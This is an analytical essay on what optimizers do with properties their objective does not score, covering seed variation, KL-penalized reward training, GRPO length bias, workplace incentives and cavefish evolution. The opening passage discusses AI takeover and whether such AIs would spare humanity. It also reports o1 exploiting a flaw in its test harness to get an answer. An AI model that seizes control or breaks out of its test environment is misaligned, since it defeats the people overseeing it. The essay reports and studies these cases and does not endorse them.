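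That is less reassuring than it sounds, because it assumes a sunlit Earth is at least as likely a starting point as a dark one. A factory that places collectors everywhere around the Sun would also block the sunlight that reaches Earth. Leaving a gap would take extra effort, and a sloppy optimizer would be no more likely than a thorough one to leave it.

Yudkowsky expects optimizers to be far from sloppy, because companies earn more from AIs that persist with hard problems. If one AI settled for a single solar panel in the woods, its makers would build another. The essay's evidence is the behavior of OpenAI's o1 model in a security test where the target computer had failed to start. The model found a flaw in the testing system, started a new copy of the target and had it print the answer. This shows persistence on an assigned task, but is little evidence that an AI would keep acquiring energy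 after its tasks were done. Yudkowsky also argues that an AI that settles for "good enough" has no reason to avoid building a successor that doesn't. This argument also applies to quantilizers, unless the starting distribution makes such plans rare.

#### Where the small preference would come from

Christiano's main evidence is that people have preferences of this kind. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and most societies would spend far more to preserve nature, help strangers or even honor gods they don't believe in. Christiano expects the preferences of AI systems to form in a similarly messy way, and knows of no convincing model of AI psychology that would make us confident an AI wouldn't care at all.

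Yudkowsky and Soares gave their fullest answer in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They doubt that AIs will pick up preferences from their surroundings as people do. Even if an AI spent a billionth of the universe on "free people getting what they want", they expect its other preferences to distort the result. Just as people who love nature might still rid it of parasites, an AI that liked humans might edit them to suit its taste. It might also grant every wish until somebody wished for humanity's destruction, hold people forever to the values of the 2020s, or count nematodes as people and build a paradise for them.

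The argument is about which variable gets the small weight. If an AI gives a small weight to the number of living humans, it will keep humans alive, but their comfort and freedom are still absent from its objective. Providing comfort and freedom uses the same small share of resources that keeps people alive, so the AI cuts them to support more people.

However, several of the examples depend on the AI ignoring what people tell it. An AI that cared even slightly about people's objections could drop a plan they hated, and people would object to most of the items on that list. A general reluctance to disturb things would also work. Even a slight reluctance would lead an AI to spare Earth without singling it out, because Earth is already there. That makes it unlike the random projects in Yudkowsky's example, where Arnault would run out of money before funding three billion of them at $77 each,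 so any particular one would probably get nothing. Nobody has shown that AIs will have such a reluctance, and an AI that values only the final arrangement of matter would not.

The amount an AI must give up to satisfy the small preference also matters. If value is proportional to resources, a billionth of everything reachable is still an enormous number of stars, and the AI would have to prefer one inhabited planet to all of them. Christiano and Greenblatt's argument requires an AI that gives up a small share of what it has, however large that share is in absolute terms. People often behave this way, but it is a further assumption that AIs would.

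#### Where the two sides stand now

In Redwood Research's notes, Greenblatt assigns probabilities to these assumptions. Greenblatt thinks it about 85% likely that AIs which had taken over would have some small motivation to keep humans alive, and about 20% likely that impatience, racing or neglect would make that motivation insufficient. The chance that a small preference exists and is enough is therefore roughly 70%. After adding deaths from the takeover itself and from AIs that want to harm people, Greenblatt estimates a 25% chance of extinction given a takeover, with about half of all people dying on average. One reader who accepted the structure of the argument put the chance that AIs would care even slightly at no more than 10 to 15%, mostly because of possible trade with aliens. The two disagree almost entirely about where the preference would come from, which is the part of the argument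 with the least evidence.

Christiano's recent statements are grim but don't rely on an indifferent AI. After joining OpenAI's board in September 2026, Christiano wrote that building superintelligence without more robust alignment would probably mean permanently losing control of it, and that "most people could die" (Axios, *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, 2026). In lectures in Toronto that November, quoted in *Driverless* (Wells, 2026), Christiano called it reasonably likely that many people would die during a takeover, or soon afterward if nobody could keep the environment habitable. In 2023, Christiano put the chance that a takeover would kill billions at about 50%, and ranked death through sheer indifference below conflict between AIs, violence during the takeover, and AIs with their own goals for Earth.

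## What trained AI models do with properties that training does not score

Training a neural network is also optimization, and its score covers very little of what the finished model does. If a language model is scored only on whether it answers math problems correctly, then the length of its answers, the language they are in, and the amount of computer code they contain are all absent variables.

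Some properties that training does not score have no link to the reward, so a tie-break can determine them. Others happen to be common among the starting model's correct answers, so rewarding correctness makes them more frequent. A quirk of the training algorithm can also change an unscored property that doesn't help the model earn reward.

### Equal scores, different models

One way to find free properties is to train the same model many times with different random seeds, which determine random choices such as the model's starting values and the order of the training examples. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, trained 100 copies of Google's language model BERT to judge whether one sentence implies another. The copies differed only in the starting values of a small final layer and in the order of the examples. On new sentences of the same kind,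 every copy scored between 83.6% and 84.8%.

McCoy and colleagues then tested sentences with the subject and object swapped. "The doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply "the lawyer visited the doctor," but a model that only checks whether the same words appear will judge that it does. The models' accuracy on these examples ranged from 0% to 66.2%, a difference that had barely appeared on the ordinary test.

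Across the wider category of examples that this shortcut gets wrong, the copies' accuracy ranged from 5% to 55%, and guessing would give 50%. So the copies differed in how much they relied on the shortcut, but none clearly avoided it.

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different models that do about equally well on held-out data. One of its examples is a model of an epidemic. Early on, infections grow at a rate equal to the transmission rate minus the recovery rate, which is 1 divided by the number of days a person stays infectious. A transmission rate of 0.3 per day with 10 infectious days gives a growth rate of 0.2, and so does a rate of 0.7 with 2 infectious days, so early case counts fit both epidemics equally well. But about 30% of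 the population is infected at the peak of the first, and less than 5% at the peak of the second. When D'Amour and colleagues fitted such a model by gradient descent, its forecast depended on the starting value for the infectious period.

The same thing happens in large networks. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in their random seeds. Accuracy on ordinary photographs averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated photographs, the standard deviation was 2.4 points.

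D'Amour and colleagues also trained 100 BERT models to rate how similar two sentences are. The models' ratings had a correlation of 0.87 to 0.90 with human ratings. They then checked whether each model rated "a doctor is walking" as closer to "a man is walking" or to "a woman is walking," and repeated this for other professions. The correlation between these gender associations and the actual share of women in each profession ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, depending on the random seed. It was always positive, so something in the data or the method was probably pushing every model the same way.

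Recent work has found similar scatter in the kind of network behind today's language models. Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, trained 278 small models on statements about 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them. Each city appeared only as a code, so the models could learn its location only from these statements. Their final losses, which measure prediction error, were all within 5% of each other. Yang and Park then trained each model on a new task about angles, using cities that were either all in the Americas or all outside them, and tested it on questions that mixed the two groups. The models' best accuracy on these questions ranged from 7% to 50%.

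The difference lay in the models' internal maps. When Yang and Park trained two poor models to imitate the internal activity of a good one, their accuracy on mixed questions rose to 28% and 27%. Training them to imitate the good model's outputs left their accuracy near the minimum. Pretraining had scored only the outputs, which many different maps could produce almost equally well. Models with lower losses did somewhat better on the new task, so the maps weren't completely arbitrary, but loss explained only about a sixth of the variation in performance.

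Safety can also depend on the seed. In the most extreme case that *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports, a small Llama model fine-tuned in the same way had a harmfulness score of 0.73 with one seed and 0.82 with another. Some of that gap may come from randomness in generating the answers.

Most of this evidence comes from small models, because pretraining large ones repeatedly is expensive. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) added 45 training runs with new seeds to five existing ones, but the largest of these models has only 410 million parameters. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) found that larger models become more alike across seeds late in training, while smaller ones never do. But it compared the models' text predictions, which are what pretraining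 scores, so the result doesn't rule out variation across seeds in properties that barely affect the score.

### Reward training with a penalty for change

After pretraining, developers often train a language model further by rewarding good answers. Many also penalize the model for moving away from the starting model, which makes it possible to calculate what should happen to properties the reward does not score.

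For a given question, let π₀(*y*) be the probability that the starting model gives answer *y*, let π(*y*) be the trained model's probability, and let *r*(*y*) be the reward. The usual penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of log(π(*y*)/π₀(*y*)) over the trained model's answers. It is zero if the model hasn't changed. Training then maximizes the average reward minus β times this penalty, where a larger β keeps the model closer to its starting point. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, give the solution, and *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) derives it in essentially these steps:

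1. Making answer *y* slightly more likely changes the objective at a rate of *r*(*y*) − β log(π(*y*)/π₀(*y*)) − β.
2. At the optimum, this rate is the same number, *c*, for every answer. Otherwise, moving some probability from an answer with a lower rate to one with a higher rate would improve the objective.
3. Solving for π gives π\*(*y*) = π₀(*y*) *e*<sup>*r*(*y*)/β</sup> ÷ *Z*, where *Z* is whatever number makes the probabilities total 1.

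This is the same Boltzmann optimizer, with *k* = 1/β and the starting model's probabilities as the initial probabilities. Answers that earn the same reward therefore keep their relative probabilities, as factory plans that differ only in hue do. Among those answers, every unscored property keeps its original distribution.

The overall average of a property that training does not score can still change. Suppose a model answers math questions in either British or American spelling, and spelling has no effect on whether an answer is right. But the British text it learned from came mostly from good textbooks, so its correct answers are in British spelling more often than its wrong ones. A correct answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one gets 0, and β is about 0.455, so *e*<sup>1/β</sup> is 9.

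| Answer | Probability before training | Multiplied by | Probability after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, British spelling | 30% | 9 | 54% |
| Correct, American spelling | 20% | 9 | 36% |
| Wrong, British spelling | 10% | 1 | 2% |
| Wrong, American spelling | 40% | 1 | 8% |

The last column comes from dividing by the new total, which is 5 times the old one. Correct answers rise from 50% to 90% of all answers and British spelling from 40% to 56%, but the share of correct answers that use British spelling stays at 60%.

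A correct answer gets the same reward whether it uses "colour" or "color". However small β becomes, the share of British spelling can't go above 60%, which it reaches when every answer is correct. In general, as 1/β increases, a property's average changes at a rate equal to its covariance with the reward among the model's current answers. Once every answer is correct, the reward no longer varies, so the covariance is zero and the average stops changing. If the reward had no maximum, the average could drift much further.

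In experiments with real models, rewards have also changed unscored properties. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) reports that rewarding correct answers to logic puzzles made a Qwen model use less code in its reasoning. Rewarding the format of its answers, or giving rewards at random, had no significant effect on code use, so the change depended on rewarding correctness. Code use may only have been correlated with the reward, as spelling was, or it may have affected the reward by leading the model into mistakes.

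### When one correct answer crowds out the rest

The formula describes the optimum of penalized training, which real training may never reach. Many developers also make the penalty very small or leave it out. Without the penalty, any mixture of correct answers is optimal, and how the algorithm searches determines which mixture the model learns.

That search tends to favor whichever correct answer is already common. Suppose a question has two correct answers, A and B, with starting probabilities of 30% and 20%, and a wrong answer with a probability of 50%. In a simple form of reinforcement learning, the model has one adjustable number for each answer. Each update changes this number in proportion to the answer's probability times the difference between its reward and the average reward. If correct answers earn 1 and wrong answers earn 0, the average is 0.5, so A's number rises in proportion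 to 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 and B's to 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10. A becomes more common relative to B, so its next increase is even larger relative to B's. If the steps are small, A's share of the correct answers grows from 60% to 69% by the time the model is right 90% of the time, and to 83% by the time it is right 99% of the time. Under the penalized formula, it would have stayed at 60%.

d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, measured this effect on problems with several correct solutions, such as coloring a graph so that no two connected points match. They combined three training methods with five types of problem, and in 14 of the 15 combinations a Qwen model gave less varied correct solutions after training. Before training, it solved 73 of 128 Python problems in more than one way. After training with one of the methods, that number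 fell to as low as 22. They also tested GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model from OpenAI. All 1,024 of its answers to one set of coloring problems were correct, but eight answers to the same problem contained only 1.16 different colorings on average.

A variable absent from the objective can end up close to a limit even if it has no link to the reward. The share of answers that used a particular coloring went to nearly 0% or nearly 100%, although every valid coloring earned the same reward. Different models settled on different colorings, as we'd expect if small early advantages determine which one a model ends up using.

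d'Aliberti and colleagues blame the optimization process, while *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) blames the objective. Both descriptions fit the example above. The average reward is the same however the model divides its correct answers between A and B, but its slope is steeper for the more common answer. d'Aliberti and colleagues also found a remedy, which was to save one example of each correct solution and keep training on all of them equally. This increased both variety and accuracy, so the model hadn't needed to give up variety to score well.

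### Why answers grew longer

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes R1-Zero, an experimental model that the company DeepSeek trained by rewarding only correct answers and a required format. During training, the model's accuracy on a mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers also became much longer, though length was not part of the reward.

Answer length was probably linked to the reward, because a model that writes more reasoning can check its work and try other approaches. DeepSeek at first limited answers to 32,768 tokens (words or pieces of words). When it doubled the limit late in training, both length and accuracy jumped, as we'd expect if the limit had been an active constraint with a positive shadow price.

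But Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, traced part of this kind of growth to the training algorithm, which is called GRPO. It works as follows:

1. The model writes a group of answers to the same question.
2. Each answer gets an "advantage," which is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Correct answers have positive advantages and wrong ones have negative advantages.
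3. The algorithm divides each answer's advantage by the number of tokens in the answer. It then makes the tokens more likely if the result is positive and less likely if it is negative.

Suppose two wrong answers each have an advantage of −1, and one is 100 tokens long while the other is 1,000. The algorithm divides each advantage by the answer's length, so it penalizes each token by 0.01 in the short answer but only 0.001 in the long one. For correct answers, the same division favors short ones. Which effect is larger depends on how often the model is wrong. *Fast-Slow Thinking GRPO for Large Vision-Language Model Reasoning* (2025) explains that on hard questions, where most answers are wrong, the result is a bias toward longer answers.

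Liu and colleagues tested this by removing both divisions and training a small Qwen model again with the same reward. Answers still grew longer as the model improved. With the original algorithm, they kept growing after improvement had slowed, but with the corrected one they did not. Wrong answers on later tests were also much shorter, and the model reasoned about as well as it had with the original algorithm. Some of the extra length therefore came with better scores, and some came only from the algorithm's arithmetic. *λ-GRPO* (2025) describes the correction as only a partial fix for length bias.

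Length is not an absent variable when the scorer rewards long answers, because the score then depends on it, whether or not the designers meant it to. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) describes a scorer that rewards length without properly checking correctness. Training against it can make a model wordier. Picking the highest-scoring of several answers favors long ones, and an automatic search for better prompts can add an instruction to elaborate. Correcting GRPO would not help, since the fault is in the scorer. When DeepSeek trained a scorer for a later model, R1, on pairs of better and worse answers, it kept the two groups similar in length to try to keep length from affecting the scores.

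### Random rewards

Another feature of GRPO, called clipping, may move unscored properties. To keep training stable, clipping stops the algorithm from pushing a token's probability up once it has risen by a set fraction since the last batch. If the fraction is 20%, a token with a probability of 1% reaches its limit at 1.2%, but a token with a probability of 90% can never reach its limit of 108%. Clipping could therefore strengthen habits that the model already has.

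Researchers have looked for this effect by giving out rewards at random, so that training does not score even correctness. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), random rewards raised one Qwen math model's accuracy on a standard test by 21.4 points, while real rewards raised it by 29.1. The researchers who reported this result suggested that clipping had strengthened a useful habit of reasoning in the style of computer code.

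Others suspect that the model had already seen the test. It could reconstruct the rest of more than half the problems from their first 60%, compared with about 4% for a Llama model. The gains also largely disappeared on a newer test, and other families of models improved little or got worse. A third group argues that the effect of clipping is too small to matter. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) adds that some runs without clipping also did well, so clipping can't explain every gain. Random rewards can clearly change a property they don't score, but the role of clipping is still uncertain.

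### Why a model mixed its languages

R1-Zero also mixed English and Chinese within a single line of reasoning. DeepSeek attributes this to the starting model having learned from text in several languages. A correct answer earned the same reward whatever language the reasoning was in, so the reward did not discourage mixing.

The penalty for change gave little protection either. DeepSeek set β to 0.001, and every 400 steps it replaced the reference model with the latest version of the model in training, so any earlier drift became part of the new reference.

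When DeepSeek trained R1, it added a reward equal to the share of words in the intended language. It tested this reward on a smaller model that also mixed languages in its reasoning. The reward kept the language consistent, whereas without it the mixing increased steadily during training. Math scores were about the same with the reward, and coding scores were slightly lower.

If the drop in coding is real, language was weakly linked to the reward, and mixing languages helped the model a little. DeepSeek accepted the loss because people found the result easier to read. But its account describes only one comparison, and such a small difference could easily be chance. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) found that when only the seed changed, its results varied by about twice the sampling error of 3.4 percentage points expected from its 1,000-question test. Without repeated runs, we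 can't tell whether mixing languages helped R1-Zero or its training just didn't prevent it.

### Do a network's parameters go to extremes?

The AI researcher Quintin Pope has objected that Russell's claim about extreme values is largely false for deep learning. The parameters of a neural network, the numbers that training adjusts, mostly don't grow to extreme values. In one theoretical model of very wide networks, the average change in a parameter approaches zero.

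This is right about parameters, but Russell's argument concerns the things that parameters affect. The optimizer sets parameters directly, like the valves in the factory. The danger is to things like the river, which can run dry while every valve is only half open. Small changes in parameters can also add up. If a network's output is the sum of a million parameters, raising each of them by 0.000005 raises the output by 5.

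Yang and Park's results also show that the size of parameter changes is a poor guide to what a model can do. When they taught their 278 models the new task, the models whose parameters changed least tended to do best on mixed questions. Judged only by the size of the change, these models might have seemed to have learned the least.

Pope's stronger point is that GPT-3 doesn't behave as though its goal were to make text easier to predict, even though training put enormous pressure on it to predict text accurately. If it could choose its own training data, it wouldn't pick the most predictable text. So even if training is a powerful optimizer, the model it produces may not be one. This objection leaves the argument about optimizers intact. But the argument that an AI would drain rivers or block out the Sun also requires the AI itself to plan toward a goal, and pressure during training doesn't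 establish that it does.

### Repeating the training

The experiments with different seeds suggest a way to test whether training pushes on an unscored property. We can train several copies, measure the property before and after, and compare the changes. If the property changes in different directions across the copies, training probably isn't pushing on it, but if it changes in the same direction in all of them, something probably is. D'Amour and colleagues reason similarly when they treat variation between models, rather than a uniform decline, as the sign of underspecification.

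A few runs aren't enough to show that training pushes a property in one direction. If each copy is equally likely to move up or down, all the copies will move the same way 25% of the time with three copies, about 6% with five, and less than 1% with eight.

Some of the apparent variation between training runs is also only measurement error. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) reports training two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each on the same task. The smaller model's error rate on the test had a standard deviation of 0.80 percentage points between runs. But the estimated standard deviation on unlimited similar questions was only 0.21 points, so most of the variation came from the particular questions in the test. For the larger model, the two figures were 2.24 and 2.08 points, so nearly all the variation reflected real differences between the runs.

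Training can also push a property in one direction while its value varies between copies of a model, as in the BERT models whose gender associations varied in strength but always had the same sign. Variation between copies can also make a push hard to see. If the reward is highest at both ends of a property's range, some copies may go to one end and some to the other, like the river that ended up either empty or full, so it helps to look at each copy as well as the average.

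When copies of a model all change in the same direction, the cause may be a common starting model, a common default, or a quirk of the algorithm like GRPO's. Further experiments can separate these explanations. Liu and colleagues changed the algorithm but kept the reward, and the part of the length increase that disappeared was due to the algorithm. In the experiments on code use, the algorithm stayed the same, and the effect disappeared when the reward no longer depended on correctness.

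We can distinguish a link from a correlation by holding the property fixed during training, as with the hue and the river level in the factory. In the spelling example, a model required to use American spelling could still learn to answer every question correctly, so spelling has no link to the reward, even if every unrestricted copy came to use British spelling more.

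## Unrewarded outcomes in workplaces, hospitals and evolution

Economists studied absent variables before AI researchers did, because employers usually want more from workers than they can measure and reward. If a school pays teachers according to their pupils' scores on tests of basic skills, for example, the pay formula leaves out curiosity, creative thinking and speaking well. Supporters of such schemes expect teachers to take more interest in their pupils generally, while opponents expect them to neglect whatever the tests don't cover. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) presents a model in which either can happen, depending on how the tasks affect each other.

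### A worker with two tasks

In a simple version of the model, a worker puts effort *t*₁ into a task that pays *b* per unit and effort *t*₂ into a task that pays nothing. The effort costs the worker

½*t*₁² + ½(*t*₂ − 1)² + γ*t*₁*t*₂.

The middle term is smallest when *t*₂ is 1, so a worker with nothing else to do would choose 1 unit of the unpaid task. Holmstrom and Milgrom also assume that people enjoy working up to a point. The number γ determines how effort on one task affects the other, making it more tiring if γ is positive and easier if γ is negative.

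The worker maximizes pay minus cost:

1. The best *t*₂ is the one where a little more effort would neither help nor hurt, which gives *t*₂ = 1 − γ*t*₁.
2. The best *t*₁ is the one where the last bit of effort costs as much as it earns, which gives *t*₁ + γ*t*₂ = *b*.
3. Solving the two equations gives *t*₁ = (*b* − γ)/(1 − γ²) and *t*₂ = (1 − γ*b*)/(1 − γ²), as long as neither is negative.

| Link between the tasks | Unpaid effort at *b* = 0 | At *b* = 1 | At *b* = 2 |
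|---|---|---|---|
| None (γ = 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| They compete (γ = 0.5) | 1 | 0.67 | 0 |
| They help each other (γ = −0.5) | 1.33 | 2 | 2.67 |

When the tasks compete, a pay rate of 1 reduces unpaid effort to 0.67, and a rate of 2 is needed to push it to its lower limit. Under the shared budget that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assumed, omitted attributes fell to their minimums. At the lower pay rate, the worker still puts some effort into the unpaid task because they care about it, even though the pay formula omits it. Their preference for doing 1 unit of the task works like a small weight in the objective, which the pay has to overcome.

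Holmstrom and Milgrom mostly study a worker without such a taste, whose cost depends only on total effort. Suppose that cost is ½(*t*₁ + *t*₂ − 1)². On a fixed wage, the worker does 1 unit of work in total and doesn't mind how it is divided, so the employer's instructions can decide the split. If the employer asks for an even split, each task gets 0.5. But if the first task then starts to pay 0.01 per unit, the worker raises total effort to 1.01 and puts all of it into that task, leaving none for the second.

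This result helps explain why many employers pay a flat wage even for work they could measure. In one of Holmstrom and Milgrom's examples, a homeowner can check whether a contractor finishes on time but can't measure courtesy or attention to detail. If the job is worthless without those, the best contract includes no bonus for punctuality.

If the tasks compete only partly, some pay is usually worthwhile. Suppose γ is 0.5, and a unit of effort is worth 2 to the employer on the paid task and 1 on the unpaid task. Each unit of paid effort displaces half a unit of unpaid effort, so, leaving risk aside, the employer should pay 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 per unit. Paying the full 2 would eliminate the unpaid effort and reduce the combined gain to employer and worker from 1.67 to 1.5. If γ is −0.5, each unit of paid effort instead adds half a unit of unpaid effort, and the best rate is 2.5, more than the paid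 work is worth on its own. Employers can also remove the link by giving the two tasks to different people. Holmstrom and Milgrom recommend putting the tasks that are easy to measure in one job and the rest in another.

### Bonuses in Chinese factories

*Testing the Theory of Multitasking* (Hong, Hossain and colleagues, 2015) reports a test of the model at five firms in southeastern China, where 126 workers packed or assembled clocks, alarms and GPS devices. Managers counted each worker's output but inspected no more than 5% of the products, and they didn't record who had made which. The researchers hired inspectors to check every item in secret. After a baseline period, each worker spent about a day with a bonus for output above a target, which came to roughly 40% of base pay, and about a day with only a letter encouraging them to work hard. Half of the workers got the bonus first.

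Hourly output rose 9.4% above the baseline with the letter alone and 25.6% with the bonus. The average defect rate was 0.9% at baseline, 1.2% with the letter and 1.6% with the bonus.

The direction of the effect on quality is more certain than its size. Hong and colleagues estimate that the bonus raised defects by 72.4% compared with the letter, but the raw averages differ by only about a third, and that difference is borderline statistically significant. The raw averages mix factories with different products. The larger estimate compares workers with themselves, but it uses the logarithm of the defect rate, which is undefined for the roughly one quarter of hours with no defects. Hong and colleagues therefore added a tiny number to every rate, which makes the estimate very sensitive to the difference between no defects and one. They report that changing this number didn't change their results.

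The bonus's effects depended heavily on how workers were usually paid. Among those on a flat hourly wage, the bonus raised output by 50.1% over the baseline and defects by 97%. Among those already on a piece rate, it raised output by only 4.9%, with no significant change in defects. The version that Hong and colleagues published in 2018 also finds a significant trade-off only among workers on a flat wage.

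The piece-rate workers were probably already working close to their fastest, so the bonus changed their behavior very little. Such a small change would have had little effect on quality even if speed and care were strongly linked, so the result doesn't show that they are unlinked. We can only tell whether an unpaid outcome is linked to a paid one if the paid one changes.

The number of sound products still rose under the bonus, so it also did more good than harm if a defective clock is merely wasted. But the harm could outweigh the benefit if the defective product is an alarm that fails during a burglary.

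### Payments to doctors in the UK

In 2004 the UK introduced the Quality and Outcomes Framework, which made up to a quarter of family doctors' income depend on a list of quality targets. *Effect of financial incentives on incentivised and non-incentivised clinical activities* (Doran, Kontopantelis and colleagues, 2011) used the records of 653,500 patients at 148 English practices to follow 23 kinds of care on the list and 19 that were never on it. It projected the trend from the three years up to early 2003 and compared it with what doctors did afterward. The table gives the differences in percentage points.

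| Type of care | First year of payments | Third year |
|---|---|---|
| Paid: tests and measurements | +14.5 | +3.9 |
| Paid: prescribing | +4.3 | +2.9 |
| Unpaid: tests and measurements | +0.3 | −5.6 |
| Unpaid: prescribing | −0.9 | −1.7 |

The first-year differences for unpaid care could easily be due to chance. By the third year, 11 of the 19 unpaid activities were significantly below their trends, 2 were above and 6 showed no clear difference. For example, treatment for osteoporosis was 12.8 points below its trend, while recording the weight of patients with osteoarthritis was 11.6 points above.

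An activity can improve and still be below trend. In the year before preparations for the scheme began, doctors tested the blood sugar of 46% of patients with high blood pressure. Four years later they tested 78%, which counts as a shortfall because the old trend pointed to 91%.

Extending a steep trend for four years is risky, particularly when it approaches 100%. Six of the paid activities also finished significantly below their trends, which neglect of unpaid work can't explain. For instance, 92.8% of patients with diabetes had a cholesterol test, compared with a projected 96.3%. Doctors may have relaxed once they reached the score that earned the maximum payment, or the projections may have been too high for paid and unpaid care alike. The scheme started everywhere at once, so Doran and colleagues had no unaffected practices to help them tell which explanation was right. Still, unpaid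 care did worse than paid care relative to trend, as we'd expect if the two competed for doctors' time.

Ho, Mercer and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of UK Quality and Outcomes Framework pay-for-performance programme on quality*, reviewed 30 studies of the scheme. For care the scheme never rewarded, they report a median change of zero after one year and −1.9 points after three. These figures all come from the 19 activities that Doran and colleagues followed, so they don't add independent support.

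The review also has evidence of improvements in care that the scheme didn't pay for. When the scheme paid doctors to record risk factors or give advice on smoking for some groups of patients, they also did more of this for groups it didn't cover. Ho and colleagues call these "halo effects". A practice that has set up a routine for one group can probably extend it to another with little extra work, which would make γ negative.

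Ho and colleagues also looked at what happened when payments stopped, which turned scored activities into absent variables. Across 31 activities, the median was 12.8 points below the expected level three years later, a far larger drop than for care that had never earned payments. Losing the payments that had been sustaining those activities is enough to explain the drop, without competition from other targets. Some of the drop may also reflect missing records, because doctors who no longer earn money by recording a check may do it without writing it down.

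### Unpaid work that other people can see

Findings from other workplaces are mixed. Hong and colleagues list several studies in which paying for quantity left quality unchanged, and one in which piece-rate workers did better work than workers on a flat wage. In Kenya and India, paying teachers for their pupils' results improved the rewarded outcomes without harming the unrewarded ones.

Hong and colleagues suspect that visibility explains why many studies found no decline in unrewarded work. In most earlier studies, managers could see this work even though they didn't pay for it, so employees who hoped to keep their jobs had reason to keep doing it well. Two of the researchers had previously tested a bonus at one of the same factories, on tasks where managers could observe quality, and found no trade-off. In another study they cite, an economics journal paid its reviewers to submit reports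 on time. The reviewers submitted their reports faster, and the quality of their recommendations to the editor, who knew their names, didn't fall. Their comments to the article's authors, who didn't know their names, became slightly shorter.

Visible work of this kind isn't fully absent from the worker's objective, because a bad reputation can lower future earnings. A pay formula therefore doesn't include everything people are optimizing, and a study that classifies outcomes only by whether they earn money will find some unpaid outcomes that remain good because of incentives outside the formula.

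Lu (2012), in *Multitasking, Information Disclosure, and Product Quality*, found that after the US government began publishing scores for some aspects of nursing home care, those aspects improved and the unpublished ones got worse. Families began to respond to the published scores when choosing a home, so a home could gain residents by raising its scores. Lu found no sign that homes had reduced the resources they devoted to quality, which suggests that they moved effort from the unpublished aspects of care to the published ones.

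Nursing homes don't seem to need a profit motive to respond to quality disclosure. In *How Do Nonprofits Respond to Quality Disclosure?*, Lu reports that nonprofit homes responded as strongly as for-profit ones. According to *Government Monitoring of Health Care Quality*, nursing homes improve several core aspects of care for an official inspection, but nearly all of the improvement disappears as soon as the inspection is over.

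### Eyes and pigment in a cave fish

Natural selection favors traits that lead to more surviving offspring. In a completely dark cave, neither good eyesight nor skin pigment does this, so selection does not reward either one unless something links it to survival. Researchers can compare the two traits in the Mexican tetra, a small freshwater fish, because its surface populations have eyes and pigment, its cave populations have largely lost both, and the two forms can still interbreed.

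Charles Darwin couldn't see how useless eyes would harm an animal in the dark, so he attributed their loss to disuse. In *Regressive Evolution in the Mexican Cave Tetra, Astyanax mexicanus*, Protas, Conrad and colleagues (2007) argue that eyes take little energy to grow but a lot to maintain. For its size, the retina uses more energy than the brain, and it uses about 50% more oxygen in the dark than in the light. It also replaces a tenth of its light-sensing discs every day. If food is scarce, the energy a fish's eyes use leaves less for everything else the fish needs. Protas and colleagues see no similar energy demand from pigment.

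Their test works like the comparison of repeated training runs, with places in the genome instead of copies of a model:

1. They crossed cave fish with surface fish and bred 539 second-generation offspring, each with its own mixture of cave and surface genes.
2. They looked for places in the genome where the cave version of a gene went with a difference in eye size, lens size or the number of pigment cells.
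3. They checked whether the cave versions mostly changed a trait in the same direction, which would point to selection, or in mixed directions, which would point to chance.

The cave version made the eyes or lenses smaller at all 12 places that affected them. It reduced the number of pigment cells at 8 of the 13 places that affected those cells and increased it at the other 5.

If each direction were a coin toss, all 12 would agree only about once in 2,000 tries, while a split at least as uneven as 8 to 5 would occur more than half the time. But this comparison makes the agreement look more surprising than it is, because random mutations damage an organ more often than they improve it. In the dark, nothing removes fish with damaged eye genes, so eyes could shrink even without selection for smaller ones. Pigment should have decayed in the same way, so the contrast between the traits matters.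 That contrast is less striking than 12 out of 12, since chance would produce one as large about 4% of the time.

Fish that migrate into caves from the surface provide a separate argument for selection. A fully isolated cave population might have lost its eyes by chance over the roughly 5 million generations it has spent underground, but surface fish keep bringing in genes for working eyes. *The importance of selection in the evolution of blindness in cavefish* presents a model in which the versions that cause blindness become the majority only when selection against the genes for working eyes is about 48 times as strong as the rate of migration.

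The eyes could also have shrunk as a by-product of selection for another trait, such as better feeding. A signaling pathway that helps build jaws and taste buds does suppress eye growth. Protas and colleagues found that 6 of the 12 genetic locations that affect eye size overlapped with locations that affect feeding, but the other 6 accounted for most of the explained difference in eye size. Borowsky, who had worked on that study, concludes in *Eye regression in blind Astyanax cavefish may facilitate the evolution* (2013) that direct selection, by-products and chance probably all play a part.

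The pigment half of the comparison is also in doubt. *A pleiotropic interaction between vision loss and hypermelanism in Astyanax mexicanus* links vision loss to darker coloring in hybrids of cave and surface fish. If blindness itself makes a hybrid darker, some of the cave genes that seemed to add pigment cells may have done so only as a side effect of blindness. The mix of cave genes that add pigment cells and cave genes that remove them would then be weaker evidence that chance shaped the pigment.

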